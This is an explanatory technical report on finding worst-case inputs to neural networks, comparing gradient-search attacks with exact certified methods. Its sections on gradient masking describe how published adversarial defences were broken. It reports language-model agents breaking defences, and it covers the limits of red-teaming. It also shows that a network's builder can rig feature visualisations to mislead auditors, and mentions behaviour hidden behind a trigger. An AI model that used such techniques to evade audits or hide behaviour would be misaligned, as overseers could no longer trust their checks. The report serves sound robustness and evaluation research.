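# Computing worst-case inputs to neural networks exactly instead of searching for them by gradient descent

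## What a worst-case input is and what counts as finding one exactly

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. A worst-case input is an allowed input that makes a chosen output as large as possible. People look for such inputs when a high value would be bad, such as a large steering error or a high score for a harmful action. The usual method is gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes an input slightly in the direction that raises the output. For some networks, one can instead compute the largest possible value and prove that no allowed input produces a higher one.

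Much of the work on this problem concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model misbehave. *Lecture 11*, a set of university course notes (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), shows an example in which noise too faint for a person to see makes a classifier label a photograph of a pig "airliner".

### The problem as an optimisation

The problem is defined by an objective f, which assigns a single number f(x) to each input x, and a set S of inputs to consider. The task is to maximise f(x) over all x in S, and M denotes the largest value. In *Global optimization of objective functions represented by ReLU networks*, Strong, Wu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a network that steers a car from a camera image, and ask how far the wheel could turn by mistake if every pixel may be off by at most 5%. Here S is the set of images within 5% of the true one, and f is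 the steering angle. For a classifier, f is usually the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one, so a positive value means a mistake.

The function is built from neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total z through an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative z with zero and leaves any other z unchanged. A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same numbers, and its outputs become the inputs of the next layer. Training adjusts the weights to suit the data, but during the search for a worst-case input the weights stay fixed and only the input varies.

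The input set S has to be limited in some way, because even f(x) = 3x has no maximum over all real x. Most often S is a neighbourhood of some ordinary input x₀. A norm measures the size of a vector, and so how far an input is from x₀. The Euclidean norm ‖v‖₂ is ordinary length, the max norm ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, and the norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. A norm ball of radius ε around x₀ contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. It is round under the Euclidean norm and a box under the max norm, where each coordinate can move up or down by up to ε independently of the others. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, also trim the box so that every pixel stays in its legal range of 0 to 1.

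Gradient search can miss the highest value even in a network with two neurons. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the distance of x from zero, and let S be the interval from −1 to 2. The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one per input coordinate, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. At x = −0.5 the slope is −1, so f increases to the left. Gradient search from there moves to x = −1, the edge of S, and stops at the value 1. That point is a local maximum, which means no nearby input in S gives a higher value. The global maximum, the highest value anywhere in S, is 2, at x = 2.

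### Bounds from below and from above

The stalled search still shows that the maximum M is at least 1, since f(−1) = 1, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once. The output at any other input in S is also a lower bound on M. But trying inputs one by one can't establish an upper bound, because the list can never be complete and an untried input might give a larger output. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the input space is effectively infinite, so ordinary testing on a large sample of points doesn't establish how the network behaves on the rest.

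Proving an upper bound requires an argument that covers every input in S. In the small example, ReLU(x) never exceeds 2 on S and ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1, so their sum never exceeds 3. This argument is a certificate, a proof that anyone can check. The bound is correct but loose because the argument leaves out the constraint that the two neurons cannot reach their limits at the same input. Dropping a constraint gives an easier problem, called a relaxation, whose maximum is never below the true one. The bounds so far place M between 1 and 3.

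Splitting S at zero closes the gap between the lower and upper bounds. For x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) is zero, so f is at most 1. For x ≥ 0, ReLU(−x) is zero, so f is at most 2. Since f reaches 2 at x = 2, M equals 2 and x = 2 is provably a worst-case input.

Many papers minimise the margin by which the right label wins, whereas this report maximises the margin by which a wrong label wins, so their signs are reversed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the minimising form, as does *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Their "lower bound" on the minimum corresponds to an upper bound on the maximum here.

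Researchers describe methods by their soundness and completeness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines these terms for a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property such as "every input in S gets the right label". A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true.

A program that searches for a bad input and returns "safe" when it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, because it returns "safe" in every safe case. It is not sound, because it also returns "safe" when a bad input exists but the search misses it. A verifier that relies on a relaxation is sound but not complete. If its upper bound falls below the danger level, the property holds. If the bound is too high, the cause may be a real bad input or just a loose bound, and the verifier cannot determine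 which.

An exact method is both sound and complete. Given enough time, it makes the lower and upper bounds meet. Abad Rocamora and colleagues likewise call a method sound and complete if it is guaranteed to find the exact global optimum, and sound if it delivers only the proved bound. They note that other authors often write "complete" to mean both.

The condition "given enough time" matters because deciding whether a ReLU network has a bad input in S is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method can grow extremely fast as the network grows. Strong and colleagues gave three exact solvers two hours on each of 785 problems, with networks of at most 800 ReLUs, and together the solvers finished 522. Liu and colleagues list termination, the guarantee that a method finishes after finitely many steps, as a separate property, but a method that has it may still take too long to be practical.

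A proof can also be about either the network as a function of real numbers or the network as a computer runs it, with rounding. In most of the literature, soundness means soundness for the real-number function. The two can differ because in single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, while in the more accurate double precision it comes out as 1. The order of additions can change results too, and on parallel hardware that order may vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on such details, and every verifier they tested certified the real-number function but failed to bound the network as it ran.

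### The linear case

For a linear function, the exact answer can be found without a solver. An example is f(x) = w · x with w = (3, −4), so that f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂.

Let S be the box in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The coordinates vary independently, so we can maximize each term separately. The term 3x₁ is at most 3, reached at x₁ = 1, and the term −4x₂ is at most 4, reached at x₂ = −1. Hence M = 7, and the worst-case input is (1, −1). The two inequalities are the certificate, since together they prove that no input in S gives a value above 7.

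Now let S be the unit ball, the points at distance at most 1 from the origin. The point (1, −1) is outside the ball, at distance about 1.41. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w · x is at most ‖w‖₂‖x‖₂. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so no point in the ball gives more than 5. The unit vector in the direction of w, (3, −4)/5 = (0.6, −0.8), reaches this bound, with f = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.

The answer changes again if the set is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. The maximum is then 4, reached at (0, −1) by moving only along the coordinate whose weight is largest in absolute value.

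All of these follow one rule. For any norm ‖·‖, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is the largest value of w · x over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1. El Ghaoui's *Dual Norm*, a page of an optimisation textbook, gives the inequality w · x ≤ ‖x‖ ‖w‖\* for every x, which bounds w · x from above over the whole ball. The dual of the max norm is ‖w‖₁, here 3 + 4 = 7, and x reaches it when each coordinate equals the sign of the corresponding weight. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of ‖·‖₁ is the max norm, here 4. For a ball of radius ε around x₀, the maximum is w · x₀ + ε‖w‖\*.

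A worst-case input depends on both the function and the set of allowed inputs, and in high dimensions the choice of set can greatly change the result. Take a 784-pixel image, the size of the handwritten digits in a standard test collection, and a linear score in which every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Over the box with ε = 0.1, each pixel can add 0.01 to the score, so the score can rise by 7.84. Over the Euclidean ball of the same radius, it can rise by only 0.28. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used the box calculation to argue that adversarial examples have a simple explanation. Even in a linear model, if there are enough pixels, many changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

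### Whether, how bad and how likely

People who ask whether a network is safe on S may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether any input in S pushes f above some danger level t. The second is how high f goes on S, and at which input. The third is how often f exceeds t when inputs are drawn at random from some distribution.

Knowing the maximum M answers the existence question for every t. Conversely, Strong and colleagues describe how to find M through yes-or-no questions. Each question is whether f can exceed the midpoint of the range where M must lie, and the answer eliminates half of that range. Seventeen questions narrow a range of width 10 to less than 0.0001. Strong and colleagues found that building the optimisation into the solver is usually faster, because successive questions repeat much of the same work.

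The yes-or-no form discards information that may matter. For a steering network, knowing that the largest error is two degrees is much more useful than knowing that some error is possible. Strong and colleagues also consider the reverse problem, in which the solver looks for the smallest change to the input that causes a given bad outcome.

The probability of a bad input depends on the distribution over inputs, but M and the existence of a bad input do not. If a coin toss decides whether each of the 784 pixels in the linear example moves up or down by 0.1, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.28. The chance that it rises by even half of the possible 7.84 is below one in 10⁴². Testing with random noise would almost certainly miss the problem, but an adversary who knows the weights would find it at once. Real networks behave similarly. Mądry and colleagues report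 that random noise seldom changes a classifier's label, while noise that follows the gradient often does. In their tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter call adversarial noise a "needle in a haystack", which is why a model can have a low average error and a terrible worst case. A proof that M is below t shows that the probability of a bad input is zero under every distribution on S, but a small probability does not limit how large M can be.

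Language models add a second source of chance, because the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises safety tests that sample one output per prompt, and says that even hundreds are probably too few to measure how readily a model misbehaves. For example, if a prompt leads to a harmful output once in 10,000 runs, 300 runs will miss it 97% of the time. We can still define a worst-case input by letting f(x) be the probability that prompt x produces a harmful output. The worst-case input is then the prompt with the highest f(x).

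A safety test that finds no failure may simply have searched badly. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, observe that the worst behaviour evaluators find by trying inputs is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. They add that evaluators cannot try every input, because there are far more strings of 20 tokens (the word-pieces that language models read) than particles in the known universe. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that defences that add randomness can also obstruct an attack so badly that the model looks much safer than it is. An attacker with a better method or more patience may still find a failure that the test missed. Only an upper bound on f rules this out, and only for the inputs in S.

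## What gradient search finds and what it leaves open

Most searches for bad inputs use projected gradient ascent, which follows the slope of the objective uphill while staying inside the input set. It works on very large networks, but it can stop well short of the maximum.

### The algorithm

For an objective f and an input set S, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write each step as

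xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η∇f(xₖ)).

Here ∇f is the gradient, η is the step size, and P is the projection, which replaces any point outside S with the nearest point inside it. A search goes as follows:

1. Choose a starting point in S, usually the original input or a random point near it.
2. Run the network forward to get f, then backward to get the gradient.
3. Add η times the gradient to the input.
4. Apply P. For a box, this means clipping each coordinate to its allowed range. For a Euclidean ball of radius ε, it means shortening the change from the centre to length ε.
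5. Record the input if its score is the highest so far, and go back to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of steps, start again from a new random point.

When the allowed inputs form a box, attacks usually replace each gradient coordinate with its sign. They do this because f is almost linear near the current input, and the signs of a linear function's weights give the best move within a box. The fast gradient sign method takes a single such step of size ε, which finds the exact maximum when f is linear.

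The same algorithm has two main uses. In an adversarial attack, S is a small neighbourhood of a real input and f is usually a measure of how wrong the classifier is. Feature visualisation aims to show what one unit inside the network responds to, so f is that unit's activation, S is the whole space of images, and the search starts from noise.

### Getting stuck

Let f(x) = x² + 0.1x on the interval from −1 to 1. The slope is 2x + 0.1, which equals −0.9 at x = −0.5, so ascent from there moves left. With step size η = 0.1, the next points are −0.59, −0.70, −0.83 and −0.98. The fifth step overshoots the interval, and the projection returns it to −1, where f = 0.9. The slope at −1 is also negative, so the search stays there. The maximum is 1.1, at x = 1, and more steps or smaller steps from −0.5 would not reach it.

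Restarting helps in this case. The slope changes sign at x = −0.05, so a search from a random start finishes at the wrong endpoint 47.5% of the time. Ten random starts all fail only about once in 1,700 attempts.

Restarts also gave encouraging results on real networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The local maxima it found were far apart but had similar values, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with much larger values might exist.

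Agreement between restarts is weak evidence that the search has found the maximum, as a larger version of the example shows. The function is now the sum of 784 copies of x² + 0.1x, one for each pixel of a small image, and each pixel can vary from −1 to 1. Gradient search moves each pixel to −1 or 1, depending on where the pixel starts. A run reaches the maximum of 862.4 only if all 784 pixels move to 1, which has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁹. A typical run ends near 788, and the standard deviation between runs is only about 3, so 100,000 restarts would almost certainly produce a tight cluster of results more than 50 below the maximum. In this example the exact answer is easy to find, because each pixel can be maximised separately. For real networks, measuring the shortfall requires an exact answer to compare against.

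### Gradients that mislead

The search also fails where the gradient is zero or wrong. Attacks on classifiers often maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right label. If the right label's score is 200 above all the others, single-precision arithmetic rounds that probability to 1 and the gradient to 0, so the search never moves. Dividing every score by 100 leaves each decision unchanged but reduces the lead to 2, which makes the gradient usable again. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, where almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero until they rescaled the scores.

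Researchers call this gradient masking, and it misled them for years. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, all supposed to withstand an attacker who knows the network's weights. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits on the input that the original papers had set.

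One of these defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers' own attack left the classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to run the classifier but a smooth approximation of it to calculate gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image, so the gradient from one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Averaging gradients over many draws reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. Accuracy fell from 46% to 9% for a defence that cleaned up each image through a long chain of computations.

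*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, points out that masking the gradients can make an attack fail without shrinking the set of bad inputs.

Both defences that survived trained the network on adversarial examples. The stronger one, from Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change every pixel by up to about 3% of its range, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for it.

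Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masked gradients, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, or random guessing finding bad inputs that gradient search misses. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of the signs may still have masked gradients.

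Evaluators then began to use adaptive attacks, which they design for the defence under test. This was an improvement, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Some of those attacks had maximised an objective whose highest value need not correspond to a misclassified image. An exact solver would not fix this, because it would only find the true maximum of the same objective.

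Croce and Hein tried to make testing less dependent on the tester's skill. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks, including gradient ascent with an automatic step size and a random search that uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but two models, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles an attack to suit each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack.

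By 2025, later analysis had shown that more than thirty published defences were ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could break defences on their own. Their best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations, and the conference version of the paper reports 37% for a group of agents. Masked gradients remain a problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes tests that calculated incorrect gradients for defences that clean images with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise.

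### Building an image from noise

In feature visualisation, the search often succeeds but produces an unreadable image. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, explain that gradients with respect to pixels tend to favour fine, rapidly alternating patterns, whereas natural photographs consist mostly of coarser ones. Plain gradient ascent therefore produces something like static. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that this resembles the patterns in adversarial examples.

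Researchers add regularisers to steer the search towards more natural, readable images. *SALVE* (2025) subtracts two penalties from the activation, one for large pixel values and one for differences between neighbouring pixels. It also randomly transforms the image at each step, so that a pattern has to produce a high activation even when slightly altered. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the image by its wave components instead of its pixels, which changes the path the search takes. Other researchers keep the search close to realistic images by using a generative model that has learned to produce them.

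Adding a penalty can move the maximum far from its original location. Subtracting 2x² from the earlier example leaves −x² + 0.1x, which is highest at x = 0.05. The original f is only 0.0075 there, which is a valid but very loose lower bound on its maximum of 1.1.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) formalise the trade-off between high activation and natural-looking images. Let p(x) measure how likely x is as a natural image, and let s(x) be a unit's activation. They look for the distribution of images that stays as close as possible to p while reaching a chosen average activation. The solution weights each image in proportion to p(x)exp(βs(x)), where a larger β puts more emphasis on activation. The most heavily weighted image maximises s(x) + log p(x)/β, which is the activation with a penalty for looking unnatural. This penalty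 is useful for finding which natural images excite a unit, but it may exclude unnatural inputs that matter when studying attacks.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied feature visualisation to the inside of a diffusion model. In their tuning runs, every search that started without a plausible image collapsed into noise. Even with a starting image and regularisers, two of the model's raw channels gave jumbled or inconsistent pictures. The search had still met its objective of raising the activations, which reached 14.3 and 11.7, compared with normal ranges of 3–5 and 2.5–3.5. Results were much clearer for features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates mixed signals into simpler ones.

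A generative model can also bias the search toward images it tends to produce, such as faces. Bladon and Bent (2026) avoided using one for this reason in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. They used a network that predicts brain activity to search for images that would excite particular brain regions. For a region known to respond to faces, the search produced eyes, noses and jaw outlines. Its best image had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. This is some evidence that the method can find what a region actually responds to, but the images were judged by eye, and the published grid replaces one of the five face results with the clearest face the method had produced.

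### Whether the maximum explains the unit

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's builder can make feature visualisations show almost anything. They added a small circuit to an image classifier, including a unit that distinguishes natural images from the synthetic ones that appear during a visualisation search. A feather unit still responded to feathers in natural images, but on synthetic images the circuit switched to a different signal, so the visualisation showed a doughnut. They could also make it show the Mona Lisa. After they altered the whole final layer in this way, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

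A second manipulation needed no such detector. Visualisations usually produce much higher activations than natural images do, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero until the activation is unusually high. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change. An auditor who relied on these pictures would learn little about how the network treats ordinary images.

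Geirhos and colleagues also found grounds for doubt in unaltered networks. They compared the activity that a visualisation of a class causes in each layer with the activity that real images of that class cause. Through the first two thirds of the network, the two were about as dissimilar as the activity from images of unrelated classes, and they became more alike only in the last third. A visualisation of a cat can therefore excite the cat output even though the network processes it differently from photographs of cats through most of its layers.

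The theoretical result applies even when the maximum is exact. If someone knows only the highest and lowest values of f and an input that gives each, the prediction with the smallest worst-case error at any other input is the midpoint between the two values, which can be wrong by half the range. This holds for neural networks in general and for piecewise-linear functions.

Two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 show why. Both start at 0 and end at 1. The first rises slowly to 0.1 at x = 0.9 and then steeply, while the second rises steeply to 0.9 by x = 0.1 and then slowly. They have the same minimum and maximum, but at x = 0.5 the first is about 0.06 and the second about 0.94.

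An exact maximum would settle whether a unit can exceed a danger level, but it would not make feature visualisation a reliable account of what the unit normally does. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore ideas rather than confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

### Text and red-teaming

Gradient search is weaker on text because tokens are discrete. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how changing those numbers slightly would affect the objective. But the changed numbers rarely match any real token. The gradient can suggest substitutions, but finding their actual effects requires running the model on each one.

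The gradient's suggestions can be badly wrong. Suppose the only allowed inputs to f(x) = x² + 0.1x are −1, −0.5 and 1, and the search for the largest value of f is at −0.5, where f = 0.2. Extending the slope of −0.9 in a straight line predicts 0.65 at −1 and −1.15 at 1. The actual values are 0.9 and 1.1, so ranking by the gradient puts the best substitution last.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such problems make automated searches on language models extremely inefficient, sometimes close to random search. Automated attacks beat human ones in image classification, but the paper reports that people still found worse failures in language models than automated methods did. The objective is also harder to write down. A wrong label is easy to recognise, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the output. Some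 judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless.

Developers therefore rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people or automated systems try to make a model misbehave. A failure is direct evidence, because testers can run the prompt again and examine the output. A clean result is harder to interpret. If testers draw 3,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and none fails, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At ten million prompts a day, that could still mean up to 10,000 failures a day. Red-teamers usually choose prompts that look likely to cause trouble, which makes failures easier to find, but the results then no longer measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

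A test that finds no failures deserves more weight if the same testers, with the same time and access, find failures in similar models, and less if the developer has just trained the model to resist the testers' usual methods. Rando and colleagues note that several defences for language models looked stronger in their original evaluations than they later proved to be. Testing may also miss behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in the model behind a trigger.

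### Gradient search as part of a proof

Gradient search remains useful because it takes little compute and works on any network with usable gradients. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass. Bladon and Bent searched through a 40-layer video model on a single consumer graphics card, whereas the exact solvers that Strong and colleagues tested often ran out of time on far smaller networks. When we only need to know whether a model has any bad input, finding one by search is enough, and no proof is needed.

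Gradient search also helps exact methods, because the value it finds is a lower bound on the maximum, and a solver can discard any part of S whose upper bound is below that value. Suppose we split the interval for x² + 0.1x, the earlier example, at zero. On the left half, x² is at most 1 and 0.1x is at most 0, so f cannot exceed 1. On the right half, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 1.1. The search that got stuck at 0.9 eliminates neither half. A search from x = 0.5 reaches 1.1, which eliminates the left half and matches the upper bound on the right, proving that the maximum is 1.1.

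## One quadratic layer, where an eigenvector is the answer

Some networks contain layers built entirely from products and squares, like the function x² + 0.1x. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two linear functions of the input, whereas an ordinary unit applies a ReLU to one. If the layer has no biases and the input set is a ball centered at zero, the worst-case input is an eigenvector of a matrix that we can compute from the weights.

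### From weights to an eigenvector

A hidden unit with weight vectors w and v outputs (w · x)(v · x). For w = (2, 1) and v = (1, 2), this is

f(x) = (2x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂) = 2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 2x₂².

A matrix Q, which is a square table of numbers, can hold these coefficients. The notation xᵀQx means that we multiply the entry in row i and column j by xᵢxⱼ and add up the results. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are equal, only the sum of their two entries matters, and we can split the 5 evenly between them. This makes Q symmetric:

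Q = [[2, 2.5], [2.5, 2]].

An eigenvector of Q is a vector e that Q merely stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that Qe = λe for some number λ, its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix with n rows has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Here they are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 4.5, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −0.5. Let p and q measure how far x extends along each of them, so p = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and q = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. In these coordinates the mixed term disappears:

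f = 4.5p² − 0.5q².

The squared length of x is p² + q², which is at most 1 in the unit ball. So f cannot exceed 4.5, and it reaches 4.5 when p = 1 and q = 0. The worst-case input is therefore (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). The opposite vector also gives 4.5, because negating x changes the sign of both factors.

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. In coordinates along the eigenvectors, f is a sum of squared coordinates, each multiplied by its eigenvalue, and the squares add up to at most 1. If the largest eigenvalue is positive, it is the maximum of f, reached when x has length 1 and points along the corresponding eigenvector. If no eigenvalue is positive, the maximum is 0, at x = 0. For a ball of radius ε, we multiply the maximum by ε².

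Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of its hidden units, so the output's matrix Q is the sum of the units' matrices with the same weights. There is one Q per output, however many hidden units the layer has. The margin between two classes is also a single quadratic function, whose matrix is the wrong label's matrix minus the right label's.

The worst case for a margin can differ from the worst case for either score. Suppose the wrong label's score is f and the right label's score is 12x₁². At (1, 1)/√2, where f is highest, the right label's score is 6, which is 1.5 higher than f. The margin, f − 12x₁², has the matrix [[−10, 2.5], [2.5, 2]]. Its largest eigenvalue is 2.5, with eigenvector (1, 5)/√26, or about (0.20, 0.98). At that input, the wrong label's score is 2.5 higher than the right label's. With ten labels, we would solve this problem for each of the nine wrong ones and take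 the largest result.

### Biases and balls around real inputs

Biases turn a hidden unit into (w · x + b)(v · x + c), which contains a linear part as well as a quadratic one. A linear part also appears without biases when the ball surrounds a real image x₀ instead of zero. If d is the change to the image, the output is

x₀ᵀQx₀ + 2(Qx₀) · d + dᵀQd,

and the middle term is linear in d. Most questions about adversarial examples are of this kind.

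Maximising xᵀQx + 2b · x over a ball is called the trust-region problem. The name comes from optimisation methods that replace a complicated function with a quadratic approximation and use it only within a small ball where it is trusted to be accurate. Adding 6q to the earlier example gives f = 4.5p² − 0.5q² + 6q. At the old answer, p = 1 and q = 0, f is still 4.5, but it reaches 6.3 at p = ±0.8 and q = 0.6.

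To prove that 6.3 is the maximum, we add 4.5(1 − p² − q²) to f. This quantity is never negative inside the ball, so the sum is at least f. The sum simplifies to 4.5 + 6q − 5q² = 6.3 − 5(q − 0.6)², which never exceeds 6.3.

Every trust-region problem has a certificate of this form. For the unit ball, a point x in the ball is a global maximum exactly when some number μ ≥ 0 meets three conditions:

1. (μI − Q)x = b, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.
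2. μ is at least as large as every eigenvalue of Q.
3. Either x lies on the surface of the ball, or μ = 0.

Adding μ(1 − ‖x‖²) to the objective never lowers it inside the ball. The second condition ensures that the new function has no separate peaks, and the first ensures that its highest value is at x. The third makes the added term zero at x, so the objective has the same value there. In the example, μ is 4.5.

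The problem is tractable, even though the function may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, because it reduces to finding a single number, μ. For any μ above the largest eigenvalue, the first condition determines x. Its coordinate along the i-th eigenvector is bᵢ/(μ − λᵢ), where bᵢ is the component of b in that direction. Every coordinate shrinks towards zero as μ rises, so bisection quickly finds the μ at which x has length 1. If all the eigenvalues are negative, the maximum may instead lie inside the ball, with μ = 0.

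The calculation becomes delicate when b has little or no component along the top eigenvector, which specialists call the hard case. In the example, which is a hard case, μ equals the largest eigenvalue, the first condition fixes only q, and the remaining length goes along the top eigenvector in either direction. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems* (Hazan and Koren, 2014) gives a method that avoids this difficulty. For a fixed accuracy, its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in Q, much like the time needed to find a single top eigenvector.

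A common way to handle biases is to append a coordinate that always equals 1 to the input. The function is then purely quadratic again, with a slightly larger matrix, and it is tempting to take that matrix's top eigenvector as the worst-case input. This is generally wrong, because the eigenvector calculation treats the extra coordinate as free to vary. For the example, the larger matrix is

[[4.5, 0, 0], [0, −0.5, 3], [0, 3, 0]].

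Its top eigenvector is (1, 0, 0), with eigenvalue 4.5. The last coordinate is 0, which no rescaling can turn into 1, so the vector doesn't correspond to any input. The eigenvalue still gives an upper bound. The extended input has a squared length of at most 2, so f is at most 2 × 4.5 = 9, which is well above 6.3. Hazan and Koren also extend the matrix, but they pair it with a second matrix that represents the limit on x, and search for the right mixture of the two.

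### What an exact answer adds

When the function is purely quadratic, gradient search on the sphere normally finds the same answer. The search can stop only at an eigenvector, and every eigenvector whose eigenvalue λᵢ is below the largest, λ₁, is unstable, because rotating x from it towards the top eigenvector by an angle θ raises f from λᵢ to λᵢcos²θ + λ₁sin²θ. *Homogeneous polynomials and spurious local minima on the unit sphere* (2020) notes that no quadratic function of this kind has a false optimum on the sphere. *Rank-one matrix estimation* (2021) adds that, when the eigenvalues all differ, gradient search with small enough steps reaches the best eigenvector from almost every starting point.

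The difficulty of the search depends on the shape of the input set. The sum of 784 copies of x² + 0.1x, one per input coordinate, has only one peak over a ball around zero, but 100,000 restarts of gradient ascent would fail to find its maximum over a box.

A linear term can create at most one false peak, meaning a local maximum lower than the global one. *New results on the local-nonglobal minimizers of the generalized trust-region subproblem* (2024) credits the proof to a 1994 paper by Martínez. Adding 0.1p to the example changes the heights of its two equal peaks to about 6.38 and 6.22. Gradient search from p = −0.5 and q = 0 climbs to the lower peak and stops there. A second search from the other side would find the higher one. *On globally solving nonconvex trust region subproblem via projected gradient method* (2022) studies a version with two starts, and gives an example in which the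 peaks are so close in height that rounding errors could make the method return the wrong one.

For a single quadratic layer over a ball, an exact method will rarely find a much worse input than a careful gradient search would, but it does provide a proof that no worse input exists. In the first example, 4.5‖x‖² − f(x) equals 2.5(x₁ − x₂)², which anyone can confirm by multiplying out the brackets. The square is never negative, so f(x) never exceeds 4.5‖x‖².

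The calculation can also provide all the eigenvectors and their eigenvalues. For a quadratic layer without biases, these determine the output at every input, which the maximum and minimum alone do not. They also show whether the worst case is isolated. If three eigenvalues exceed a danger level, the output also exceeds it at every input of length 1 that combines their three eigenvectors.

Neuroscientists have used similar mathematics to describe cells in the visual system. *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields* (Berkes and Wiskott, 2006) develops tools for interpreting units with both a quadratic and a linear part. The tools are meant to find the image that excites a unit most and the changes to that image that barely affect the unit's response.

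### Reading digits from the weights

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed using bilinear layers to make language models easier to analyse. The output of a bilinear layer is a sum of contributions from pairs of input features, so researchers can study each pair separately, whereas in a ReLU layer the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once. Sharkey hoped that this would eventually support stronger claims about safety, including predictions about a model's behaviour without running it. The note suggested several ways to break down the weights, but did not propose eigenvectors as worst-case inputs.

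Pearce, Dooms and Rigg introduced the eigenvector analysis in *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues developed it further in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Each network had a linear embedding layer that converted pixels into an internal vector, then one bilinear layer, then a linear layer that produced the scores. They computed the eigenvectors for each score and used the embedding weights to display them as images.

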